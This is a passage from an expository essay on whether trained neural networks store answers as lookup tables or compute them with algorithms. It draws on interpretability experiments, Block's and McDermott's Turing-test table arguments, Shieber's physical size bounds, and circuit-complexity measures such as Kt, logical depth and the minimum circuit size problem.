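Other researchers have since built fact-storing layers by hand instead of trying to decipher trained ones. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses the most literal design, with three rows for each possible pair of a subject and an answer, or 3 million rows for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) stores facts far more compactly, using an encoder followed by a decoder. As facts are added, the storage this design needs grows at the slowest rate information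 theory allows, but layers that hold more facts are harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

These designs show that we can understand how a fact-storing layer works as a whole even if its individual neurons have no meaning of their own, but they don't show that trained models use the same designs. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), small transformers with the same number of parameters stored roughly two to eight times as many facts when they only had to answer their training questions as they did under a stricter test, apparently because the attention layer stored some of the facts. Counting the neurons in one part of a network can therefore miss some of the facts the network stores.

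The experiments with looped models showed that storing more facts takes more parameters but not more serial steps. But networks recall more than facts. Beckmann (2026) points out in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that multiplying by a grid of weights amounts to retrieving stored lists of numbers, scaling them by the inputs, and adding them up. Llama's addition neurons also work this way, so a network that uses retrieval hasn't necessarily stored the final answer.

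### Removing rarely used directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) compared arithmetic and factual recall by damaging a model and measuring which abilities survived. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model whose training data are public.

The method relies on *loss curvature*, which measures how sharply the prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose moving in one direction adds 5 to the error on one example in a thousand and nothing on the others. The average error rises by only 0.005, so the direction looks almost flat. A move that adds 0.5 on every example raises the average by 0.5, a hundred times as much. Curvature averaged over many examples should therefore be low in directions that serve single memorized passages and high in directions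 that many examples share.

The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens. In three late layers, they then kept only the highest-curvature parts of two weight matrices, which together accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
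| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues had searched for the layers and settings that best suppressed memorized text while preserving general performance, which partly explains the size of the drop in recitation. They did not select the edit for its effect on arithmetic.

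Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. All of these facts are stored, so the method's effect depends on how often the model uses a fact as well as on whether the answer is stored or computed.

In one arithmetic problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same reasoning and correctly found 80 and 160. The edited model still chose the right operations, but it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

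The model may have memorized sums that the edit removed, or it may add with a small, precise mechanism that most text doesn't use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The second is realistic because removing the 28 neurons in Llama also destroys most of the model's ability to add, although those neurons are not a table of sums. Curvature depends on the text used to measure it, so a mechanism used for few of those 20 million tokens would look flat even if it could add any two numbers.

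## Whether a table is only an optimized program

A model like OLMo-2 could get sums right by memorizing the answers or by adding. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether such a difference matters. Their usual example is a machine that holds a conversation, and they ask whether it is intelligent.

### A conversation by lookup

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass any such test of up to an hour by looking up every reply. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with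 it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. A tidier version stores a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might type and one reply on each branch.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in that exact conversation. Yet the machine has a sensible reply stored for anything the judge could type, so the judge could never tell from its replies that it lacks intelligence. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. By this standard, Martians who process information very differently from us could still be intelligent, as long as they didn't look up every reply.

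### Compiling a program into a table

Drew McDermott (2013) argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that such a table could be an intelligent program in another form. Compilers often rewrite code to make it faster without changing its output. McDermott proves that a series of such rewritings can turn a program that holds a conversation of limited length into Block's table.

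We can follow the steps on a toy program. On each turn the judge types 0 or 1, and the program replies whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The conversation lasts three turns:

```
total = 0
repeat 3 times:
    read b
    total = (total + b) mod 2
    if total = 1, print "odd"; otherwise print "even"
```

The compiler then rewrites it as follows:

1. It unrolls the loop, writing out the body three times so that nothing repeats.
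2. It anticipates the inputs. After each "read b", it adds one branch for b = 0 and another for b = 1, and copies the rest of the program into both.
3. It folds the constants. Within a branch, the compiler knows every input so far, so it can do the additions itself. After the inputs 1 and 1, the total is 0, so it replaces the whole calculation with an instruction to print "even".
4. It flattens the nested branches into a single list, with entries such as "if the inputs so far are 1, 1, print 'even'".

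The list has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries, one for each sequence of inputs the judge can type. It gives the same replies as the original program, but it contains no total and does no addition.

McDermott's version starts from a program that models Aunt Bertha and updates a store of her beliefs after every message. McDermott then expands the program into a tree, with a countdown that stops the expansion when the hour is up. Even if messages are limited to 500 characters and consist mostly of common words, about 10³⁶⁷ are possible, so a tree for some 50 exchanges has well over 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries. If the program stored the belief that Bertha's husband is called Herb, that belief disappears in the expansion, just as the total did, and the reply "Herb" instead appears separately in an enormous number of branches.

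The table also has to store a delay for every character it types. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both instantly would fail the test. The delays record the time she would spend thinking, which the table saves by looking up its answers.

McDermott then asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, given that its abilities never changed. No step seems plausible. McDermott concludes that if the original program had mental states, we should grant them to the table too, and describes it as having "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan".

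### Stopping partway

Suppose the toy conversation lasts 20 turns. We can make the series even more gradual by having the compiler expand only a few turns at a time. The program then looks up its replies within each block of turns and carries the total from one block to the next. It needs a set of replies for each of the two possible starting totals, except in the last row, where the total always starts at 0.

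| Turns expanded together | Stored replies | Times the program carries the total forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 5 | 124 | 3 |
| 10 | 4,092 | 1 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 0 |

Every row is a working program that stores some results and computes the rest, as Hellman's chain tables do. As with the block sizes for multiplication, no row marks the point where the algorithm becomes a lookup table. This is the best support for the idea that "algorithm" and "lookup table" only name the ends of a scale.

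The compiler's steps have very different effects, though. Unrolling 20 turns makes 20 copies of the loop body, so the program grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Giving a looped transformer a separate copy of its layers for each pass does the same thing, and nobody would call the result a table. Anticipating the inputs, however, doubles the program at every turn. Folding the constants then removes the total, the one thing all the branches had in common. The boundary between a program and a table is vague, but storing 4 replies is still very different from storing 2 million.

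### What happens when the conversation gets longer

We can extend the toy conversation from 20 turns to 30 by changing one number in the original program, but the table has to grow from about 2 million entries to about 2 billion. McDermott's proof shows that the program and the table behave identically up to a fixed time limit. It doesn't cover what happens when the limit changes.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson supposes that one person never needs to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits with another to be convinced that the other is conscious. A table of every possible exchange up to that length would be absurdly large but finite, so in principle a computer could pass the Turing Test by looking up its replies. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass therefore has to argue that they would need too many resources. The table would, because its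 size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson considers the possibility that every program able to pass is as inefficient as the table, but finds no compelling evidence for it. Today's language models are good evidence against it, since they hold long conversations with a tiny fraction of that storage.

Aaronson also reports a bolder claim from critics of the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. The critics replied that his argument is persuasive only if we picture something as simple as a giant table. They said a compact, efficient program would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason, since otherwise nobody could explain how it managed with so little storage. If the critics are right, a compact program would have a mind because it was compact, even though a table with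 identical replies would not. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter".

### The longest test a table could pass

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, converted the exponential growth into a time limit. If we could store one bit in every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, roughly the smallest scale at which current physics makes sense, the part of the universe that could affect us would hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. Each further bit of conversation doubles the table, so a store of that size can cover only about log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or roughly 670 bits. English text is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the table can cover about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe held 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would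 be about 800 words, or under five minutes.

Shieber (2014) refined the estimate in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 17 bits per second, so doubling the machine's storage lengthens the test it can pass by only 0.06 seconds.

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, with its size estimated from its age | 36.6 seconds |
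| A universe ten times as old | 37.2 seconds |
| Only the region from which a signal could arrive before the test ends | about 27 seconds |
| The same, if capacity depends on surface area instead of volume | about 18 seconds |
| A machine one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The third row no longer depends on the size of the universe. An entry is useless if light can't carry it to the judge in time, so a larger universe wouldn't allow a longer test. The surface-area limit comes from work on quantum gravity.

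Block anticipated the objection about size. Block estimated that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit in a head-sized space. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit applies however finely matter can be divided, but accepts the point about logical possibility.

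The two positions are therefore compatible. Block shows that sensible replies don't logically guarantee intelligence, while Shieber shows that in our universe, a machine that passes even a short unrestricted test is almost certainly not using a complete table. Shieber doesn't claim this proves the machine is intelligent, since some other argument against its intelligence might succeed.

### Where the work went

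A third reply is that compiling the table only moves the work earlier. The toy program does three additions in each conversation, while the compiler does 14 to build the table. To fold the constants in a branch of Aunt Bertha's program, the compiler has to work out how the program would react to the message on that branch. To build the full table, it has to take the program through every conversation Bertha could have. If thinking consists of going through such steps, the thinking happened during construction, and the lookup only retrieves the results.

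McDermott describes the transformations as "perfectly mindless". That is plausible for unrolling a loop or flattening a list, but less so for constant folding, because McDermott also assumes that such a program has mental states when it runs, and constant folding does much of the same computation.

When people build the table, McDermott accepts that they have only done the work earlier. If an actor pretending to be Aunt Bertha answers the judge live, the judge is obviously talking to a person. Instead, 10³⁶⁷ actors could each prepare a reply to one possible message before it arrives. With more actors, they could stay two messages ahead, then three, until they had recorded the entire tree in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the delay between preparing a reply and the judge receiving it becomes so long that the judge is no longer talking to the actors. A table made this way therefore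 only transmits their thoughts and can't count as a contestant in its own right.

Block disagrees about the delay and contrasts the table with a two-way radio. Someone who replies over a radio has to hear the questions, but the table's programmers never see what the judge types. Block concludes that the table has a capacity to respond that a radio lacks, although he still thinks the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

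McDermott's two gradual arguments are hard to reconcile. The actors and the compiler could produce the same table, entry for entry, yet the argument about the actors implies that the table merely transmits other people's thoughts, while the argument about the compiler implies that it has mental states of its own. The table's history might make the difference, but then a proof about its contents can't settle whether it is intelligent. If history doesn't make the difference, at least one of the two series must lose or gain something important without a clear boundary. If that can happen, the argument behind McDermott's question about the compiler is much less persuasive.

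Block would probably not accept the table's history as the answer. In the original paper, Block considers a case close to McDermott's construction, in which programmers fill in the table from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha, and says it does not change the point of the example.

### What McDermott has to assume

McDermott's proof requires a conversation with a time limit, a finite list of possible messages, and a program whose random choices can be fixed in advance. Those conditions are reasonable for a Turing Test, but the conclusion about intelligence needs two more premises.

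One of McDermott's stated assumptions is that a computer model of a person is possible and would have mental states, leaving aside conscious experience. He notes that anyone who rejects this doesn't need Block's machine as an argument, since they already think that no program is intelligent.

The other premise is that rewriting a program without changing its replies also preserves its mental states. Compilers guarantee only that the replies stay the same, and Block's central claim is that the right replies are not enough for intelligence. The proof doesn't establish this premise, and McDermott supports it mainly by saying that no step in the rewriting looks like the one where a mind disappears. He therefore concludes only that we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

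Michael Pelczar defends the second premise in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He argues that beliefs and desires are the features of a brain that are mainly responsible for how its owner is disposed to behave, and that the brain's wiring affects behaviour only through the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. A table whose outputs depended on its inputs in the same way would therefore have the same beliefs. Opponents can accept these claims about behaviour and still say that a belief includes some of the wiring. Pelczar replies that nobody has given a good reason to include it.

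### Whether size can matter

The most obvious reason is efficiency, and Pelczar rejects it. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to regulate their body temperature, but both regulate it. Similarly, a machine that needs far more storage than a brain might still think, but less efficiently. Pelczar adds that no level of efficiency stands out as the minimum for intelligence, and that we would still be intelligent if beings with more efficient brains existed.

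This works well against any fixed limit on size. It works less well against a criterion based on growth, which compares how storage rises as conversations get longer and needs no cut-off. However, a growth rate describes a method that works at many lengths, while a finished table for a one-hour test has only one size.

Block argues that requiring an intelligent machine to avoid exponential growth entirely might rule out human minds, because they may only postpone it long enough for practical purposes. But if postponing it is enough, some improved version of the lookup machine might qualify. Block also describes a program that might avoid exponential growth but is arguably not intelligent. It simulates the motion of every particle in a person's body, and for a longer conversation it only has to keep solving the same equations.

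Compactness is therefore a doubtful definition of intelligence, but it is much more useful as evidence of how a program works. A program far smaller than its table has to reuse something across conversations, as the toy program reuses its total. If we change the total once, all the later replies change with it. The table has no equivalent, so to rename Aunt Bertha's husband we would have to edit every branch where the name affects a reply, while the original program would need one new belief.

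An algorithm and a lookup table get their answers in different ways, whether or not a machine using either one has a mind, so we can distinguish them without deciding what intelligence is. McDermott's proof is compatible with this, because two programs can give the same answers and still store very different things.

### Networks too small for the table

Every language model with a limit on the length of its conversations has an equivalent table, for the same reason that Aunt Bertha's program does, but the model is too small to contain it. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 16 trillion bits, and log₂ of 16 trillion is about 44. By Shieber's measure, a complete table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 44 characters, or nine words. A model that responds sensibly to arbitrary messages longer than this can't be looking up a separate reply for each one.

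The word "arbitrary" is essential because Shieber's argument assumes that the judge samples from the whole range of possible exchanges. If a machine can handle at most half of them, its chance of succeeding on more than 75 percent of a random sample is at most about 1 in 500 for 100 exchanges, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. But if the questions are known in advance, a machine can pass a test of 1,000 questions with only 1,000 stored answers. Shieber makes a similar point about rigged demonstrations, in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine has been prepared for. A high score on published questions that may have been in a model's training data is therefore weak evidence against memorization, however large a table covering all possible exchanges would be.

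Ruling out a complete table leaves many other designs. Block suggests combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. McDermott objects that "tricks" could mean any programming technique, and that nobody has shown how to shrink the full tree to a practical size without solving hard problems in AI. The objection is fair for open-ended conversation, but it doesn't apply to narrow tasks such as three-digit multiplication, where a large model has room for the complete table.

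## Measuring where one trained network lies

An algorithm and a lookup table differ in how fast their storage grows as inputs get longer, but a trained network with a maximum input length has only one size. Growth is a property of a family of circuits, and nothing in a trained network determines which family it belongs to. Suppose a network stores the parity of every 20-bit string in a table of 1,048,576 rows. We could extend it to longer strings by doubling the table for each extra bit, or by adding one gate per extra bit that combines the previous answer with the new bit. Both families contain the same 20-bit network, but the first grows exponentially and the second linearly.

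Growth rates also leave out constants, which can matter more than the growth rate at a given input length. Even with a constant of 1, an algorithm that takes n⁵ gates for n bits takes 3.2 million at 20 bits, about three times as many as the table has rows. It becomes smaller than the table only at 23 bits.

A recent result shows how far apart the two kinds of statement can be. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive constant c. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false. According to Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm's exponent is at most proportional to

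n × log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Ignoring constants, though, the factor multiplying n is still 0.97 for a million variables, and it reaches one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables.

### Three networks with 20 input bits

Some measures do apply to a single network, and three idealized ones are enough to compare them. Each gives a yes-or-no answer for every string of 20 bits:

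- The *random network* stores a function that someone made up by flipping a coin for each string.
- The *parity circuit* computes parity with 19 gates, each equivalent to a table of four rows.
- The *parity table* stores the parity of every string in 1,048,576 rows.

The simplest measure divides the number of bits a network stores by the number of bits in the function's truth table. The random network and the parity table both score 1. The parity circuit takes 235 bits to write down by Frandsen and Miltersen's count, so it scores about 1/4,500.

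This measure can be wrong in both directions. A network that ignores ten of its input bits and looks up the other ten in a random table scores 1/1,024, although every entry it stores is arbitrary. The 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition aren't a lookup table, but they score far worse than one. They have about 12,000 weights each, or 5.5 million bits in total, while a complete table of the two-digit sums takes only 80,000 bits.

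### What each further input costs

We can instead measure how much storage a single network adds for each new input by first holding some of the input bits fixed. When the last ten bits are always 0, the parity circuit needs only nine of its gates and the parity table needs only 1,024 of its rows. When those bits can vary, the circuit needs ten more gates and the table needs 1,047,552 more rows. A finite network therefore has a growth curve, but it stops at the network's maximum input length.

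Researchers can rarely tell which parameters in a real network are used for which inputs, so they measure this growth indirectly. For example, Varma and colleagues tracked how large the parameters had to become as networks memorized more examples.

High storage per training example doesn't prove that a task lacks a pattern, however. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, studied a task in which the learner has to identify which group a new string belongs to. Strings in the same group share fixed values at a few bits, and their other bits are random. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, ten of them fixed. A learner that has seen only one string from a group can't tell which bits matter, so it has to keep a large share of the 1,000. After ten strings from the group, a random bit has a 1 in 512 chance of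 having had the same value every time, so about two of the 990 random bits still look fixed. The learner can then store about a dozen positions and their values, which takes roughly 130 bits.

Brown and colleagues proved that on such tasks, every learning method with nearly the best possible accuracy must store a number of bits proportional to the total length of the training examples. With enough data, an exponentially smaller model can suffice. The proof assumes that the groups are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language. Still, a network may store a lot per example because it had too few examples.

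### Training on longer inputs

Another approach is to train separate networks on inputs of different lengths and record the size of the smallest one that works at each length. We would call the method an algorithm if those sizes were 9, 14 and 19 gates for 10, 15 and 20 bits, and a table if they were 1,024, 32,768 and 1,048,576 rows. This approach also identifies the n⁵ algorithm correctly. Although that algorithm is larger than the table at both 10 and 20 bits, it grows 32-fold between those lengths, while the table grows 1,024-fold.

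The curve describes a training method, not any one network. Gradient descent might find a circuit for 10-bit inputs and a lookup table for 20-bit inputs. If it finds only tables, the curve grows exponentially even when a small circuit exists.

Some networks, including many transformers, accept inputs longer than any in their training data, so we can test them on such inputs. A plain table has no entries for those inputs, so success is good evidence of an algorithm. Failure is harder to interpret, because an imprecise algorithm can fail too. For example, the carry estimates in Qwen3-4B become less reliable when a carry has to pass through a long row of 9s.

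### Description length with a charge for time

Leonid Levin's measure *Kt* combines the length of a program with its running time. For a string x,

Kt(x) = the minimum of |M| + log₂ t,

where M is a program that outputs x in t steps and |M| is its length in bits. The logarithm comes from search. Trying every program of length ℓ for t steps takes about 2^ℓ × t steps, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time that a blind search would take to find x.

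To apply Kt to a function, we write its truth table as one string. For parity, a short program produces this string. It starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of everything so far with each bit flipped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. Twenty rounds produce the full table in about a million steps, which adds 20 bits to Kt. If the program takes 200 bits, Kt is about 220.

For the random function, the program almost certainly has to contain the table. A lemma in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) shows that the chance of a random string having a description more than γ bits shorter than itself is less than 1 in 2^γ. The chance of saving more than 20 bits out of 1,048,576 is therefore less than one in a million, and the time term in Kt can only increase the total.

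The value of Kt depends on the programming language. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that description length is fixed only up to an additive constant, even when running time is not counted. A language could include the random network's table as a built-in command, which would make the table's Kt tiny. Ordinary languages contain no such command. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a table of a million bits, but it matters more for a task as small as two-digit addition.

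Kt also counts the time needed to write out the whole table, whereas a network answers one question at a time. Applying Kt to single answers doesn't help, because "print 1" is a very short program for any answer that is 1.

Finally, Kt is impractical to compute. Trying programs in order eventually finds it but takes exponential time. Whether a fast method exists is a long-standing open problem.

### Slow to produce

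Charles Bennett defined an object's *logical depth* as the time that a program close to the shortest possible length takes to produce the object. Logical depth is high for objects that have a short description but take a long time to produce.

Logical depth can't distinguish a simple pattern from noise. Parity and the random function both have low logical depth, because the short program for parity writes its million bits in about a million steps, and a program that just prints the random table takes about as long.

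A deep function would be one that maps each 20-bit program to whether it stops within a trillion steps. Its definition is short, but filling in its table by running every program takes up to 10¹⁸ steps, and nobody knows a short program that does it much faster. A stored table is most useful for this kind of function, since one lookup can replace a trillion steps. A hundred-layer network that gave the correct answer for every program would have to store the results or use an unknown shortcut. As with Kt, though, finding a function's depth requires finding the shortest programs for it, and no general method can do that without a time limit.

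### The function and the mechanism

The measures applied to the three networks give:

| Measure | Random network | Parity circuit | Parity table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest circuit for the function | 47,000 to 160,000 gates | 19 gates | 19 gates |
| Kt of the truth table | over a million bits | about 220 bits | about 220 bits |
| Logical depth | about a million steps | about a million steps | about a million steps |
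| Bits the network stores | 1,048,576 | 235 | 1,048,576 |
| Bits it needs when ten inputs are fixed | 1,024 | 105 | 1,024 |
| Answers that change if one stored row is wrong | 1 | 262,144 | 1 |

The measures in the top three rows depend only on the function. The parity circuit and the parity table compute the same function, so no measure of this kind can distinguish them. The measures in the bottom three rows depend on the mechanism, and on these the parity table scores the same as the random network.

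The last row follows from how many strings depend on each stored entry. Each entry in the parity table is used for only one string, while each entry in a gate's small table in the parity circuit is used for a quarter of all strings. An error in a gate's entry reverses the final answer for every string that uses it.

Qiu and colleagues make a similar distinction for derivation depth, which they measure both from a minimal core of facts and from everything the system has stored. Adding shortcuts to the store changes only the second measurement.

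To measure the mechanism, we have to count storage in the form in which the network reads it. If we compressed the parity table before counting, the 200-bit program would replace the million rows, and we would be measuring the function again. An error in one place can also have wide effects in a network that only memorizes. Yang and Yang's construction packs many labels into a single parameter, so changing that parameter can spoil many unrelated answers.

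Measures of the mechanism show whether a network uses a table, and measures of the function show whether the function requires one. The parity network uses a table, although parity can be computed without one.

### The minimum circuit size problem

To find out whether a table was necessary, we would need to know the size of the smallest circuit. The *minimum circuit size problem* (MCSP) is to decide, given a complete truth table and a number s, whether any circuit of at most s gates computes the function. Schnorr proved that the parity of n bits takes exactly 3(n − 1) two-input AND and OR gates if NOT gates are free. For three bits, whose parity has the truth table 01101001, the answer is therefore yes for s = 6 and no for s = 5. For 20 bits, the minimum is 57 gates, or 19 if gates can compute the parity of two bits directly. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and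 Jackman, 2025) lists the best bounds for six kinds of function, and parity is the only one whose exact size is known.

A laptop can check a proposed 19-gate circuit on all 1,048,576 inputs in well under a second, since this takes about 20 million gate operations. Finding the circuit is much harder, because there are up to 2²³⁵ descriptions of that length to try.

Since solutions are quick to check, MCSP is in NP, and any proof that it has no fast algorithm would also prove that P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect to live to see a proof. A week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he feels a proof "is not far". The evidence that MCSP is hard is conditional. Kabanets and Cai showed that it has no polynomial-time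 algorithm if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography relies on them.

Whether MCSP is *NP-complete* (as hard as any problem in NP) has been an open question for nearly fifty years. Researchers have settled it for several variants, including one that restricts the circuits to two levels and another that asks about circuits with several outputs.

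The variant closest to machine learning is *partial MCSP*, which gives a function's outputs for only some inputs, as training data do. In 2020 Rahul Ilango proved that this problem is hard if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. Since OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, his proof no longer shows that the problem is hard, and later results that relied on the hypothesis, such as *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), have also lost their support. Fortnow notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. For partial MCSP, Shuichi Hirahara has proved NP-hardness without the hypothesis, using randomized reductions.

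Carmosino and colleagues looked for a way to extend Ilango's 2020 method to full MCSP. The method requires a function whose smallest circuits are well understood but not too simple, and they proved that parity is too simple. A successful extension would have relied on the same hypothesis, so it would no longer show that MCSP is hard.

Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* gives what he considers the strongest evidence yet that the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is NP-complete. The evidence comes from a setting where circuits can also consult a random function. One obstacle to a full proof is a result, cited by Carmosino and colleagues, that under plausible cryptographic assumptions one common type of reduction can't establish NP-completeness for an approximate version of MCSP.

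Even a fast method for MCSP might only tell us whether a small circuit exists, without finding one. In *A Relativization Perspective on Meta-Complexity*, Ren and Santhanam (2021) constructed a hypothetical setting in which deciding is easy but no deterministic polynomial-time method can find a small circuit, even approximately. Any proof that the two tasks are equally easy for such methods would therefore need techniques that fail in that setting.

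### When nobody finds a small circuit

Finding a small circuit proves that a table is unnecessary, but failing to find one doesn't prove that a table is needed. The standard way to compute a Fourier transform of N numbers takes about N log N operations, and nobody improved on this growth rate from the 1960s until November 2026, when, as Aaronson reports, OpenAI proved that the number of linear gates needed is about N√(log N). For a million numbers, this reduces the factor multiplying N from 20 to about 4.5, ignoring constants. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a method for multiplying integers in fewer than n log n steps.

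Showing that a table is necessary requires proving a lower bound for that particular function. For AND and OR gates, the best bound that Carmosino and colleagues list is about 5n, or roughly 100 gates for 20 bits. In November 2026 OpenAI proved a stronger kind of bound for checking whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the first faster-than-linear bound for Boolean circuits on such a problem. For a list of n items, the bound is n times some power of log n. This is an important theoretical advance, but the bound is still far below the 47,000 gates that almost every 20-bit function needs.

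Cryptography gives a more basic reason for caution. A *pseudorandom function* has a small circuit built around a short secret key, but no efficient program can distinguish it from a random function from its outputs. Suppose a fourth network stored the table of such a function, with a 128-bit key. Every feasible test would probably give the same result as for the random network, even though anyone who knew the key could replace the table with a short program.

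We know the random network needs its table because its answers came from coin flips, and the counting argument shows that almost all such functions have no small circuit. The truth table alone would not have shown this. The same applies to facts in language models. Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't find a procedure behind Pythia's recall of athletes' sports, but this is weak evidence that none exists. A better reason to expect a table is that athletes' names have little to do with their sports.
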